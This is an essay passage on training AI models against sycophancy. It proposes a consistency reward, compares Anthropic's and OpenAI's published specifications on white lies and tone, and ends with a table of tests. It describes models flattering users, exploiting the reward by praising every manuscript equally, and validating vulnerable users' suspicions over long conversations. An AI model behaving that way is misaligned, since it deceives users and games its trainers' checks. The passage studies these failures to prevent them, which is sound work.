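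Trainers could teach this with groups of prompts about one piece of work. Several imaginary users submit the same manuscript. One is nervous, one wants blunt bullet points, one hopes to hear that it is finished and one hopes to see a rival's book dismissed. A grader, which could be another model, scores each reply twice. It first judges how well the style suits the user, then disregards the style and records what the reply conveys about the manuscript's quality. If aᵢ is the rating conveyed to user i, ā is the average rating and there are n users, the reward for the group could be

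average style score − λ × (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)²,

where λ sets how much the trainer cares about consistency. If the nervous writer's reply conveys 8 out of 10 and the blunt one conveys 5, each is 1.5 away from the average, and the group loses 2.25λ. Kind wording costs nothing as long as both writers come away with the same opinion of the book.

A model can easily exploit this reward by praising every manuscript equally. The template of praise in Africa and Mani's models suggests that training for consistency could even reinforce this habit. The prompts therefore also need to include worse versions of the manuscript, such as one without the chapter that explains the ending.

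The grader should list and compare the serious faults each reply mentions, as well as the overall ratings. Otherwise it could miss a model that, under pressure to please, gives both writers 6 out of 10 but mentions the impossible coincidence only to the blunt one. Even with the list, the grader might mistake tact for a higher rating, and penalising the tact would make the model colder again.

The evidence that this would work is indirect. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate, which is a reason to reward style and accuracy separately. Pulipaka and colleagues made one model both firm and warm, but only by prompting it.

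On questions of taste, two founders with opposite preferences should get opposite recommendations. A reward that required the same recommendation for both would repeat the mistake of penalising all agreement. Trainers would have to label which parts of a reply answer a question about the user and which answer a question about the thing being judged, and people will sometimes disagree about the labels.

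### What two developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the behaviour they are aiming for, and both distinguish style from substance in much this way. Anthropic's document is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revises often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises in a user's question.

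#### White lies

Askell and colleagues want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" the people it talks to. This rules out white lies, such as telling someone that you love a present you dislike. Jacobo's answer about the dress would violate this standard, however kindly he meant it. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and say it gently.

The rule is deliberately stricter than ordinary human morality. Askell and colleagues argue that Claude's position and influence differ from any one person's. A model that talks to millions of people can damage trust in all its answers by telling lies that each seem harmless. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, describes a similar code of his own but concedes that many good people tell white lies more freely.

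OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes tone, style, truthfulness and objectivity as defaults. A user can change tone and style implicitly, but can change truthfulness and objectivity only by explicit instruction, because these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Requiring an explicit request keeps the change visible. Under this scheme, a model shouldn't tell a white lie because the user seems to want one, but it could offer false reassurance to a user who had expressly asked for it.

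The difference may be smaller than it looks, because a reply that someone has knowingly requested is hardly a deception. A more serious problem is that a developer can request flattery without the user knowing. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), developers who build products on OpenAI's models can also override defaults of this kind, and their users may not know that the developer's messages exist. OpenAI promises not to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it.

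#### Tone and performance

OpenAI's approach to tone fits the founder's request well. For example, if a user asks a model to talk like a realistic pirate, the request implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. A user who writes tersely can also get terse answers without asking for them. The facts in the answer belong to the other category and should not change.

Anthropic and OpenAI both allow performative statements, but on different grounds. Anthropic's constitution separates sincere assertions, which Claude puts forward as its own view, from "performative" ones, which both Claude and the user understand are not its view. Playing devil's advocate or a character in a story therefore doesn't break the honesty rule. This is close to the position of philosophers who define lying in terms of assertion, and it has the same weakness, since it depends on the user sharing that understanding.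 OpenAI relies on the instruction instead. Someone who requests a speech in favour of rent control has asked for a one-sided argument, so the model can write one.

#### Sycophancy, and the limits of a rule

Both companies tell their models not to be sycophantic. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI adds that the factual part of an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, which is the principle behind consistency training. In the same version, OpenAI says that when users show signs of delusion or mania, the model should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas.

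The main objection to such rules is that writing them down doesn't produce the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's specification already prohibited sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The thumbs-up reward encouraged it. OpenAI accepts that training can teach behaviour that contradicts the specification, and that a model may give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons. It has since published a set of test scenarios to measure how well its models comply.

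Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* raises a different worry, about warmth itself. Lonely, grieving or vulnerable people may talk for hours to a system designed to be personable and have their views repeatedly validated. A rule against lying gives them limited protection, because a model can encourage someone's suspicions of their family by sympathising with each feeling, without asserting anything false. Training that checks one reply at a time would miss this. The consistency test would have to cover whole conversations and check whether, by the end, the model's assessment of the family has drifted towards the user's without new evidence.

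The table matches each kind of agreement with a test, a target for training and the risk that most needs watching.

| Case | Test | Training target | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincere agreement (Sydney) | Ask a question the model reliably answers correctly, with and without the user's false claim | The same correct answer to both prompts | The model learns to ignore users who have real evidence |
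| Deference (museum date) | Vary the strength of the user's evidence, with users who are right and users who are wrong, and count "uncertain" separately | A change in credence that fits the evidence, and an honest statement of the result | The model retreats into uncertainty, or trusts evidence that anyone could invent |
| Preference adaptation (company name) | Change only the user's hopes and preferred style, then change only the quality of the work | Free choice of style, with an assessment that follows the work and the user's purpose | The model praises everything equally, or becomes cold |
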